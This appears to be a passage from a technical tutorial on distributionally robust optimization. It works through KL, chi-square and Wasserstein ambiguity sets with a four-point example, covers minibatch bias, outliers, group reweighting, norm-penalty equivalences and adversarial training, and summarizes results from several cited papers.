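The four losses have variance 1.25, so the approximation gives $\lambda=2.5$ and a worst-case risk of $1.5+\sqrt{0.25}=2.0$. The approximation becomes less accurate as the radius grows, and for large radii it gives a risk above 3, the largest loss in the data.

| Radius | $\lambda$ | Weight on the point at 3 | Worst-case risk | $m+\sqrt{2rV}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.88 | 0.30 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
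| 0.1 | 2.41 | 0.42 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| $\log 4\approx1.386$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.36 |

If the loss is normally distributed under the nominal distribution, the logarithm is exactly quadratic in $1/\lambda$ and the formula holds at every radius. Kuhn and colleagues give this result for a linear loss and a Gaussian nominal distribution.

Chi-square balls behave in almost the same way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case risk over a chi-square ball of radius $r$ is exactly $m+\sqrt{rV}$, as long as the formula for the worst weights gives no negative values. For the four points and a radius of 0.2, this risk is again 2.0. The worst weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the tilted dataset from the first section is the worst case of this ball. Zeng and Lam, in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*,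 describe the general pattern for φ-divergences, in which the leading correction to the mean is the product of the standard deviation of the loss, $\sqrt r$ and a constant that depends on $\phi$.

The variance term appears because reweighting can raise the average loss only when losses differ across points, and can raise it more when they differ more. A model with a loss of 1.7 on every point has a worst-case risk of 1.7 at any radius. ERM selects a model with losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 over this one because its average loss is only 1.5. Training against a KL ball of radius 0.1 selects the model with equal losses, because the other model's worst-case risk exceeds 1.7.

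Minimizing the worst-case risk has two advantages over adding a standard-deviation penalty to the loss. The worst-case risk never rises when the loss on a point falls, whereas a standard-deviation penalty can rise if that loss was already low. The worst-case risk is also convex in the parameters whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of convex functions. The variance of a convex loss need not be convex.

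### Training a model

Differentiating the dual form with respect to the model's parameters gives $\sum_i q^*_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$. This is the ordinary gradient with each point weighted by $q^*_i$ instead of $1/n$. If the dataset is small enough to process in full at every step, training can alternate between the weights and the model:

1. Compute the current model's loss on every training point.
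2. Find $\lambda$ by bisection, raising it when the divergence of the weights exceeds $r$ and lowering it when the divergence falls short.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, and return to step 1.

Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before exponentiating leaves the weights unchanged and prevents numerical overflow, which in single precision occurs once $\ell_i/\lambda$ passes about 88.

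The alternative is to run gradient descent on $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together. Hu and Hong show that the dual objective is jointly convex in both if the loss is convex in $\theta$, so a convex learning problem stays convex with one more variable. For neural networks, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, keep $\lambda$ between two limits, since the gradient can otherwise change arbitrarily fast. The lower limit is a small constant $\lambda_0$, which is equivalent to adding a slight KL penalty to the objective. The upper limit is $\lambda_0+C/r$, where $C$ bounds the loss. For the four points, the upper limit is about 30, far above the optimal $\lambda$ of 2.41, so it does not affect the solution.

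A common shortcut is to fix $\lambda$ instead of the radius. This makes the weights easy to compute but leaves the size of the ball uncontrolled. As the losses shrink during training, a fixed $\lambda$ gives increasingly even weights. With a fixed radius, $\lambda$ shrinks along with the losses. The dual form applies unchanged in new settings. For example, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to train language models on human preferences.

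### Why minibatches give biased gradients

Large models are trained on minibatches, small random samples of the data. In ERM, the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, because the objective is an average. The KL objective is the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a batch average is lower in expectation than the logarithm of the full average. Minibatch estimates of the worst-case risk are therefore too low on average.

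For the four points, with $\lambda$ fixed at 2.41, the term $\lambda\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is 1.75 on the full dataset. Its average over the six possible batches of two points is 1.67. Over batches of one point, its average is 1.5, the ordinary average loss, because a single point gets all the weight in its batch. Training one example at a time with weights normalized inside the batch is therefore the same as ERM.

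In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a broad class of φ-divergence balls, this bias shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the batch size if the distribution of losses has no large gaps. Their experiments used chi-square balls and the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction of losses. On digit and ImageNet classification with linear models, the bias was negligible at batches of about 10, and training needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than full-batch methods.

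That finding does not carry over safely to KL. In *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear model to 20,640 California housing records with a KL penalty and the same batch-normalized weights. Batches of 1,000 worked well, but with batches of 10 or 100 the method usually ended at a worse objective value than their alternative. This is likely because KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, so a few points can hold much of the total weight, and most small batches contain none of them.

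Besides larger batches, researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Occasional large batches.** Levy and colleagues use a small batch at most steps and now and then draw a much larger one. They correct the gradient by the difference between the large batch and the average of its two halves, divided by the probability of drawing a batch of that size. This matches the bias of a very large batch at a small average cost. In their experiments, though, the extra noise made it worse in practice than plain minibatches of a well-chosen size.
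- **A running average.** Qi and colleagues keep an estimate $s$ of the full average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ and update it at every step with the newest example. The example's gradient then gets the weight $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}/s$. Since the denominator draws on many past batches, the method works with a constant batch size, even a single example.
- **A different objective.** Gladin and colleagues change the divergence slightly so that the objective becomes an ordinary average.

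The last of these is the most recent, and it starts from an identity. The logarithm of a positive number $x$ is the minimum over $a$ of $a+xe^{-a}-1$, so a second auxiliary variable can remove the logarithm from the KL objective. Minibatch gradients are then unbiased, but they contain raw exponentials, which vary enormously between examples and can overflow. Gladin and colleagues replace the exponential with a softplus function, which grows only linearly for large inputs:

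$$\min_{\theta,\alpha}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{\rho}\log\big(1+\rho\,e^{(\ell_i(\theta)-\alpha)/\lambda}\big)\Big\}.$$

This corresponds to a divergence called Safe KL, under which no point can have more than $1/\rho$ times its original weight. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the solution approaches that of the KL problem. A large $\rho$ leaves a visible gap from the KL solution, while a very small one slows convergence. In the housing experiment, $\rho=0.001$ was the best compromise among the values tried. The user still has to tune $\rho$, but unlike the minibatch bias, the approximation error does not depend on the batch size.

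### What it costs compared with ERM

Each step takes nearly the same amount of computation as an ERM step, plus some exponentials and one or two extra scalars to update. Older methods stored and updated a separate weight for every training point, which Qi and colleagues consider unsuitable for datasets with millions or billions of examples. For convex losses, their accelerated method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the same order as ERM, although it evaluates each example at two successive models. The constants are worse than for ERM because the bounds on the gradient noise contain the factor $e^{2C/\lambda_0}$, so the guarantee is weak when the largest loss is many times $\lambda_0$.

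Increasing the radius $r$ of the KL ball also reduces the effective sample size. A standard measure of this size is the exponential of the entropy of the weights, which equals $ne^{-r}$ for weights on the boundary of the ball. At $r=0.1$ the effective sample size is about 90 percent of the data. At $r=2.3$, the radius that covers every group making up at least 10 percent of the data, it is about 10 percent, which raises the risk of overfitting.

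### Losses with heavy tails

Hu and Hong prove that the dual form gives a finite answer if and only if $\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is finite for some $\lambda$ under the nominal distribution. If this condition fails, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius.

To see why, suppose that the loss exceeds $L$ with probability $L^{-k}$ for large $L$, as in a Pareto distribution. Mixing the nominal distribution with a fraction $\delta$ of its own tail beyond $L$ gives a divergence of at most $\delta\log(L^k)=\delta k\log L$, so a ball of radius $r$ allows $\delta=r/(k\log L)$. The tail portion adds at least $\delta L=rL/(k\log L)$ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as $L$ increases. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-L}$, the same calculation gives $\delta L=r$, which stays bounded.

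The empirical distribution always meets the condition because it has finitely many losses, and this can hide the problem. With heavy-tailed losses, the worst-case risk computed from the sample keeps rising as the sample grows. A modeler who sees this can bound the loss or choose another distance, but total variation and Hellinger distance will not help. Hu and Hong show that every ball in those distances contains a KL ball, so its worst-case risk is also infinite.

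### Outliers and mislabeled points

Exponential weighting gives more weight to points with high loss, whether they are hard to fit or recorded wrongly. Suppose 100 records consist of 25 copies of the four-point dataset, and a clerk enters one of the 3s as 30. At $r=0.1$, the worst distribution gives that record 7.9 percent of the weight, up from its empirical weight of 1 percent. The multiplier on the KL constraint rises from 2.41 to 13.3, and the worst-case risk rises from 1.99 to 3.82.

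The bad record also raises the multiplier on the KL term, which makes the weights of the other records almost even. The 24 correct records with a loss of 3 get 25 percent of the weight, whereas the records with that loss would get 42 percent without the error. Because one bad record uses up most of the radius, the model loses most of its protection against a real shift toward the hard cases.

This is easy to detect because the multiplier $\lambda$ is much larger than $\sqrt{V/(2r)}$ computed without the few highest losses, and a handful of points hold a large share of the weight. Someone should inspect those points by hand before trusting the model.

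If inspection is not practical, the modeler can cap the weights. A cap at twice the original weight would limit the bad record to 2 percent of the total weight. Safe KL includes a cap, but at the recommended $\rho=0.001$ it allows a thousandfold increase, so it has no effect in a dataset of 100 records. The cap protects against outliers only when $\rho$ is much larger, and then the ball is no longer close to a KL ball.

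Gladin and colleagues also train against a distance that combines transport with a KL penalty for leaving some data unmatched, which is meant to tolerate distant outliers. The objective is still a logarithm of averaged exponentials, so points with high losses still gain weight. On handwritten digits with 25 percent of the labels corrupted, their softplus method reached lower objective values than an earlier method that minimizes the raw exponentials. This result is evidence about the optimizer rather than resistance to outliers, though they also report better predictions in a test with 85 percent of the labels corrupted.

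Statisticians usually do the opposite with outliers and give suspicious points less weight. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of the estimators that do this result from optimizing against the best distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst. For a KL ball, the best distribution gives point $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\lambda}$. But this also reduces the weight of any rare group on which the model does badly, which is the kind of group DRO is meant to protect. We cannot tell from the losses alone whether a high-loss point is an outlier or a member of such a group.

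### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Researchers often describe the inner maximization as an adversary who sets the weights after seeing the model. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed that in classification this adversary can have so much freedom that robust training makes no useful difference. Their results cover φ-divergence balls, including KL balls.

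Suppose first that the loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The adversary moves weight from right predictions to wrong ones, and the result depends only on the share of wrong predictions. At $r=0.1$, an error rate of 10 percent becomes a worst-case error rate of about 26 percent, and 20 percent becomes about 40 percent. Worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, except that classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 100 percent are tied. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

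In practice, training uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss. Hu and colleagues prove that with such a loss, if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. Intuitively, if a score favored the less common label at some input, the more common label would have the higher loss. The adversary would then add weight to the more common label, making the score even worse, so reversing the score is always an improvement.

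The conclusion is weaker in practice, where models are limited and data is finite. Hu and colleagues show that, for a model with a single real-valued output, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. For KL with $\lambda=1$, the steeper loss is the exponential of the original loss. Let $m$ be the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ then becomes $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. A badly misclassified point with $m=-10$ has a gradient of size about 1 under the logistic loss and about 22,000 under the exponential loss. Robust training can therefore produce a different classifier from ERM with the original loss, but the difference comes from greater sensitivity to extreme points and need not make the error rate more robust.

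The result does not rule out robustness in regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss. A steeper loss can then lower the worst-case risk the user cares about, if the data contain no serious outliers.

A related problem affects models large enough to fit every training point. If all training losses are zero, the worst-case risk over a KL ball of any radius is also zero. The model is then optimal for both ERM and robust training, even if it does badly on new data from some group. The symptom is a near-zero worst-case training risk with large differences between groups on held-out data.

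### Restricting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues respond by letting the adversary change only the proportions of groups in the training data, not the weights within a group. The user chooses the groups, for example by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection. The dual form still applies, with each group's average loss $R_g$ in place of the loss of each point, so the adversary multiplies the weight of a group's points by a factor proportional to $e^{R_g/\lambda}$. With few groups, finding these weights takes negligible time.

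The protection depends on how we choose the groups. If we divide the four-point dataset into the pair at 0 and 1 and the pair at 2 and 3, the group averages are 0.5 and 2.5, and the worst-case risk at $r=0.1$ is 1.94, close to the unrestricted 1.99. If we pair 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, both averages are 1.5, so reweighting the groups cannot raise the risk above 1.5 at any radius. Grouping also reduces the harm a bad record can do, because the record can gain weight only along with its whole group.

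Hu and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained with ERM, plain KL and group-restricted KL, using classes as groups and a radius of 0.5. The table gives percentage error rates on held-out data for five of their eight datasets. The worst-mix error is the highest error under any change in class proportions within the radius.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Plain KL | Grouped KL | Worst-mix error: ERM | Plain KL | Grouped KL |
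|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| mnist | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Plain KL training had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all five datasets and a lower worst-mix error on only two. The grouped version cut the worst-mix error sharply on three, but on satimage it did no better than ERM and had a much higher ordinary error. These tests favored the grouped version, since they used the same groups and radius as its training. A shift that didn't follow the group boundaries would have been a harder test.

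## Training against a Wasserstein ball

Because a Wasserstein ball lets the training points move, its dual is harder to evaluate than the KL dual. Both duals replace the search over distributions with a search over a single multiplier, but the Wasserstein dual also requires a search, for each training point, over the places that point could move to. This second search has a closed-form solution for some losses. For neural networks, there is usually no guarantee of finding the best solution.

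### The dual form

A transport plan out of the empirical distribution specifies where the mass at each training point goes. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of destinations for the mass that starts at $z_i$. The resulting distribution $Q$ is the average of the $Q_i$. It lies in the ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$ if some such plan satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}\big[d(z,z_i)^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

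As with KL, we set a price $\lambda\ge0$ on transport and let the plan break the limit. The quantity to maximize is then

$$\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_i}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big].$$

The training points no longer share a budget, so we can choose each $Q_i$ separately. The best choice puts all of its mass where the bracket is largest. Minimizing over the price gives the dual form:

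$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

These steps show only that the right side is at least as large as the left. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved equality at order 1 for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt extended the result to every order $p\ge1$ and every nominal distribution, provided the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

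We can picture an adversary who moves each training point to a place where the loss is higher, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. The adversary moves points a long way when $\lambda$ is small and leaves them in place when it is large. When the transport limit binds, the minimizing $\lambda$ is the one at which the transport cost of the adversary's moves is exactly $\varepsilon^p$. At that $\lambda$, two destinations may be equally good for some point, and the adversary can then split the point's mass between them.

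### The four points on the whole line

For the four-point dataset with loss $\ell(z)=z$ and points free to move anywhere on the line, the order-1 inner problem maximizes $z-\lambda|z-z_i|$ over $z$. If $\lambda<1$, this objective grows without bound as $z$ increases, so the supremum is infinite. If $\lambda\ge1$, moving the point never increases the objective, so the supremum is $z_i$. The smallest $\lambda$ that gives a finite supremum is therefore 1, and at radius 0.5 the worst-case risk is $0.5+1.5=2.0$.

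Many distributions attain this value, including the tilted weights and the slide by 0.5 from the first section. Moving only the point at 3 to 5 also attains it. One long move adds as much to the order-1 distance as several short moves of the same total length, and with a linear loss it also raises the expected loss by the same amount.

At order 2, the inner search maximizes $z-\lambda(z-z_i)^2$ over $z$, and the maximum is at $z=z_i+1/(2\lambda)$. The dual form becomes $0.25\lambda+1.5+1/(4\lambda)$. Its minimum is again 2.0, at $\lambda=1$, but now the only distribution that reaches this value is the one that shifts every data point up by 0.5.

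### The order must match the growth of the loss

Now suppose the loss is $z^2$, whose average over the four points is 3.5. At order 1, the inner search maximizes $z^2-\lambda|z-z_i|$, which grows without limit in $z$ for every $\lambda$, so the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius. For example, a radius of 0.5 allows 0.5 percent of the mass to move 100 units, from 3 to 103, which adds 53 to the expected loss. Moving a tenth of that mass ten times as far also stays within the radius and adds about 503.

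At order 2 the inner search is over $z^2-\lambda(z-z_i)^2$. For $\lambda>1$ its maximum is $\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}z_i^2$, so the dual form is

$$\min_{\lambda>1}\Big\{0.25\,\lambda+3.5\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\Big\}=\big(\sqrt{3.5}+0.5\big)^2\approx5.62.$$

The minimizing penalty is about 4.74. At that penalty, the adversary multiplies every position by 1.27, so the point at 0 does not move and the point at 3 moves to 3.80.

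On an unbounded data space, whether the worst-case risk is finite depends on how fast the loss grows compared with $d^p$. If the loss grows faster, the worst-case risk is infinite because no penalty on moving the data can bound the adversary's gain. If it grows more slowly, any positive penalty is enough. If the two grow at the same rate, the penalty per unit of $d^p$ has to stay above the ratio of the loss to $d^p$. With a linear model, absolute error, hinge loss and logistic loss grow linearly in the data, so order $p = 1$ is enough, but squared error grows quadratically and needs $p = 2$.

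For a given radius, raising the order shrinks the ball, so a higher order is not automatically safer. At radius 0.5, order 1 lets 0.5 percent of the mass move 100 units, whereas order 2 lets only 0.0025 percent move that far. A modeler who worries about rare, distant outcomes therefore loses most of the protection against them by switching from order 1 to order 2.

Limiting the data space also makes the worst-case risk finite, but its value then depends on the limit. For the loss $z^2$ at order 1 and radius 0.5, the worst-case risk is 10 if $z$ must lie between 0 and 10, and 55 if it must lie between 0 and 100. This remedy is therefore appropriate only when the data really have that bound.

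When loss and transport cost grow at the same rate, the adversary may approach the worst case without reaching it. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, all the data sit at 0 and the loss is $\max(0,z-1)$. At radius 0.5 the worst-case risk is 0.5. Moving 1 percent of the mass to 50 gives an expected loss of 0.49, and moving 0.1 percent to 500 gives 0.499. So the slope of the loss in regions where there will never be any data can determine an order-1 guarantee.

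### Losses that give a finite convex program

The inner search is easy when $\ell$ is concave in the data, because subtracting the convex transport cost leaves a concave function. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require only that the loss be the largest of $K$ concave pieces, since one can search each piece separately and keep the largest value. They then use convex duality to turn the searches into constraints. The result is a single convex program with one block of variables for each pair of training point and piece, and its size does not depend on the radius.

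The most useful case is a piecewise-affine loss, $\ell(z)=\max_k(a_k\cdot z+b_k)$, with data confined to a region $Cz\le g$ for some matrix $C$ and vector $g$. The worst-case risk is the minimum of $\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_i s_i$ subject to

$$b_k+a_k\cdot z_i+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(g-Cz_i)\le s_i,\qquad \|C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\|_*\le\lambda,\qquad \gamma_{ik}\ge0$$

for every point $i$ and piece $k$. The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the largest value of $a\cdot v$ over moves $v$ of length 1. The variables $\gamma_{ik}$ account for the limits of the region. If the distance is the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the ∞-norm (the largest single change), the whole problem is a linear program.

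The four-point dataset with $\ell(z)=z$ and positions of at most 3 shows what the $\gamma$ terms do. The loss has one piece, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the constraint on positions has $C=1$ and $g=3$. For $\lambda<1$, the optimal choice is $\gamma_i=1-\lambda$, which gives $s_i=z_i+(1-\lambda)(3-z_i)$. The objective is then $3-\lambda(1.5-\varepsilon)$. If the radius is below 1.5, the optimal $\lambda$ is 1 and the worst-case risk is $1.5+\varepsilon$, the same as when positions are unbounded. Beyond that radius, the optimal $\lambda$ is zero and the risk stays at 3, because the adversary has already moved every point to 3.

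To train a model, we minimize over $\theta$ and the auxiliary variables together. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the problem stays convex if the slopes $a_k$ and intercepts $b_k$ are linear in $\theta$, as they are for a linear classifier with hinge loss. The problem generally becomes nonconvex if the loss is the smallest of several affine pieces instead of the largest.

### Linear models and norm penalties

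If the loss is convex and the data can move anywhere, order 1 gives a simpler answer. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the loss, meaning the smallest number such that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the worst-case risk is exactly

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\varepsilon L.$$

If the data space is restricted, the same expression is an upper bound. The proof follows the four-point example. When the penalty per unit of distance is above $L$, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty. When it is below $L$, moving a point far enough in some direction raises the loss minus the penalty without limit, because once a convex function reaches a given slope in a direction, its slope never falls below that value further out.

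Consider logistic regression, with features $x$, labels $y=\pm1$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$. Suppose the adversary can move features but not labels. The slope of the loss in the margin $y\,\theta\cdot x$ approaches 1 for badly misclassified points, and moving the features one unit changes the margin by at most $\|\theta\|_*$. Robust training is therefore the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*,$$

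which is ordinary regularized logistic regression with the radius as the penalty weight. It costs no more to train than any other penalized model.

The penalty depends on the choice of distance. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. The ∞-norm gives the sum of absolute coefficients, the lasso penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Under this norm, moving every feature by the same amount counts as the same distance as moving just one by that amount. The 1-norm gives the largest absolute coefficient. For coefficients 3 and 4, these penalties are 5, 7 and 4 times the radius.

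Squared error can be treated similarly with the order-2 Wasserstein distance. Moving the features by a distance $t$ changes the residual of a linear regression by at most $t\|\theta\|_*$, so the root-mean-square residual can rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The worst-case risk is the square of this maximum root-mean-square residual, $\big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$. The figure of 5.62 above comes from this formula with a mean squared error of 3.5 and a coefficient norm of 1.

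Kuhn and colleagues see such results as helping to explain why regularization works well in practice. The equivalence also means that, for these models, a norm penalty can produce any predictor that the Wasserstein ball can. The ball does give a reason to prefer one norm over another, and it lets us interpret the penalty weight in terms of how far the data might move.

If $L$ is the same for every model, the penalty adds the same amount to every model's risk, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same minimizers at any radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point this out for the newsvendor problem. If a seller loses one unit of money for each item ordered above or below demand, the loss has a slope of magnitude 1 in demand, whatever the order quantity. The same happens in regression with absolute error if only the labels can move. A modeler who uses an order-1 ball to guard against noisy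 labels in such a regression, with no limits on the labels' range, gets the ERM model with a larger reported risk.

At the other extreme, when the radius is very large, the penalty dominates and the data stop mattering. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio problem, the robust portfolio approaches equal weights on all assets as the radius grows, for natural choices of the ambiguity set.

### Why distance from the boundary matters

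Under a KL ball, worst-case classification error ranks classifiers in essentially the same order as ordinary error. Under a Wasserstein ball, worst-case error also depends on how close the correctly classified points lie to the decision boundary. Suppose two classifiers make no training errors, and every point lies 1 unit from the boundary of the first and 0.1 units from the boundary of the second. With a ball of order 1 and radius 0.05, the adversary can push 5 percent of the mass over the first boundary and 50 percent over the second.

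The adversary's best strategy here is to move the points nearest the boundary first, until the budget runs out. Gao and Kleywegt show that a greedy procedure solves problems in which the loss is 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. Discontinuous losses can make the worst-case risk too sensitive to small shifts in the data. For example, if all the data sit at 0 and the loss jumps to 1 immediately to the right, the worst-case risk is 1 at every positive radius, even though the average loss is 0.

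A model with zero loss on every training point has zero worst-case risk over a KL ball. Its worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball can still be large, because the adversary can move the points to places where the model's loss is high.

### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input, so the inner search can have many local maxima. A search that stops at a poor one underestimates the worst-case risk. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) introduced an influential way to avoid this problem. It fixes the penalty for moving data points instead of the radius of the ball, and sets that penalty high enough to make the inner search easy.

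Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of Euclidean distance. Subtracting $\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2$ lowers the curvature in every direction by $2\lambda$, so the penalized objective is concave once $\lambda>\beta/2$. The loss $z^2$ has $\beta=2$, which is why the four-point calculation at order 2 needed a price above 1. Training then repeats three steps:

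1. Draw a minibatch.
2. For each example, start at $z_i$ and take several steps of gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2$.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, using the average loss at the moved points.

With ten ascent steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations per example instead of one. However, for a fixed penalty coefficient, the objective is a plain average over training points, so minibatches do not introduce the bias they do under KL.

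The dual form certifies the result with an upper bound on its worst-case risk. For any penalty $\lambda$, the worst-case risk at order 2 is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ plus the average of the penalized maxima, at every radius $\varepsilon$. For the four points with loss $z^2$ and $\lambda=4.74$, the bound is $4.44+4.74\,\varepsilon^2$. It equals the exact worst-case risk of 5.62 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but exceeds it at $\varepsilon=1$ (9.18 versus 8.24) and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ (4.48 versus 3.88). The bound is exact when $\varepsilon^2$ equals the average squared distance that the adversary moves the points, which the user can measure after training.

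The certificate covers only small radii. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $2\lambda$ times the displacement, so with $\lambda>\beta/2$ no point moves farther than the gradient's length divided by $\beta$. For a deep network, $\beta$ can be very large and is hard to compute. The argument also needs a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero. With a smaller $\lambda$ the algorithm still runs, but the ascent may miss the true maximum, and then the value it reports is not an upper bound. Even a valid certificate bounds only the average loss, not the loss on any single input.

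### Adversarial examples and gradient penalties

An adversarial example is an existing data point with a perturbation designed to make the model err, and adversarial training fits the model to such points. Kuhn and colleagues note the connection with DRO. In the usual version each example may move by at most $\varepsilon$, and training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|z-z_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,z).$$

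A model's per-example worst case is its worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, where the radius limits the longest distance any example moves instead of an average distance. Every distribution in that ball also lies in the balls of finite order with the same radius, so the per-example worst case is never higher than the worst-case risk at order 1 or 2.

| Adversary, radius 0.5 | Loss $z$ | Loss $z^2$ |
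|---|---|---|
| Order 1: average move at most 0.5 | 2.0 | infinite |
| Order 2: root-mean-square move at most 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.62 |
| Order infinity: every move at most 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.25 |

For the loss $z^2$, the order-2 adversary leaves the point at 0 in place and moves the point at 3 by 0.80, whereas the per-example adversary moves all four points by 0.5. Per-example limits suit threats that affect every input similarly, such as an attacker who can change each image slightly, while a shared budget suits shifts that may leave most cases alone and damage a few badly.

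The difference is large for confident predictions. Take a logistic model with a margin of 10 on every training point, and let $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*=1$. The per-example adversary can reduce each margin only to 9, which raises the average loss from 0.00005 to 0.00012. The order-1 adversary can move a small fraction of the mass far past the boundary, which raises the average loss by 1.

For small radii, these adversaries act, to first order, like a penalty on gradients. Moving point $i$ by a distance $t_i$ can raise its loss by about $t_i$ times the dual norm of its gradient. If the average of the squared moves is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the largest increase in the average loss is about $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square gradient norm. If every move is at most $\varepsilon$, it is about $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm. For the four points with loss $z^2$, these approximations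 give 5.37 and 5.0, compared with the exact 5.62 and 5.25. A small KL ball instead penalizes the spread of the losses across points, regardless of how steep the loss is at each one.

### Solving the convex case without a large program

The convex programs above grow quickly with the number of data points, features and loss pieces. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) avoid building these programs in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*. Their method still requires a loss that is the maximum of $K$ pieces, each convex in the model's parameters and concave in the data, so it does not extend to general neural networks.

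Only the shared transport budget ties the training points together, so the algorithm gives each point its own budget and computes the highest loss the adversary can reach from that point within it. The adversary needs at most two destinations per point, so the algorithm goes through pairs of pieces of the loss function and searches over how to divide the mass and the budget between them. An outer search adjusts the Lagrange multiplier on the shared budget until the individual budgets average to the permitted total. The points are independent for any given multiplier, so the algorithm can process them in parallel. The running time grows linearly with the number of points and quadratically with the number of pieces.

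The method trains a model by alternating between finding the worst distribution for the current parameters and taking a gradient step to reduce the loss on it, then averages the parameters over the steps. Chen and colleagues warn that a distribution that is worst for one model can often be exploited by another, so computing the worst-case data once and retraining on it does not solve the robust problem.

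The experiments used synthetic data with piecewise-quadratic losses and ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The first comparison, with the commercial solvers MOSEK and Gurobi, covered only the inner problem of finding the worst distribution for a fixed model. With 10 data points, 500 dimensions and up to 10 pieces in the loss, the new method took about as long as MOSEK. With three pieces and either 500 points in 500 dimensions or 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, the new method finished, but MOSEK ran out of memory and Gurobi exceeded a ten-minute limit. When MOSEK finished, its objective values matched those of the new method to a relative error of about $10^{-5}$.

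For the full training problem with 100 points and 100 dimensions, 50 steps took 160 seconds. The method thus helps mainly by making larger problems solvable, though these datasets are still small for machine learning. A user whose model reduces to a norm penalty does not need the method.

### Choosing the transport cost

The transport cost determines which changes to the data use little of the adversary's budget, and the simplest mistake in choosing it is to leave features in their original units. For example, a lender's linear model might have a coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar of income and 0.1 per year of age. Under Euclidean distance in raw units, changing income by one dollar has the same transport cost as changing age by one year. The coefficient norm is 0.100, and income contributes almost nothing to it. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead, both coefficients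 are 0.1 and the norm is 0.141, with income and age contributing equally. The two versions of the model make identical predictions, but robust training penalizes them differently.

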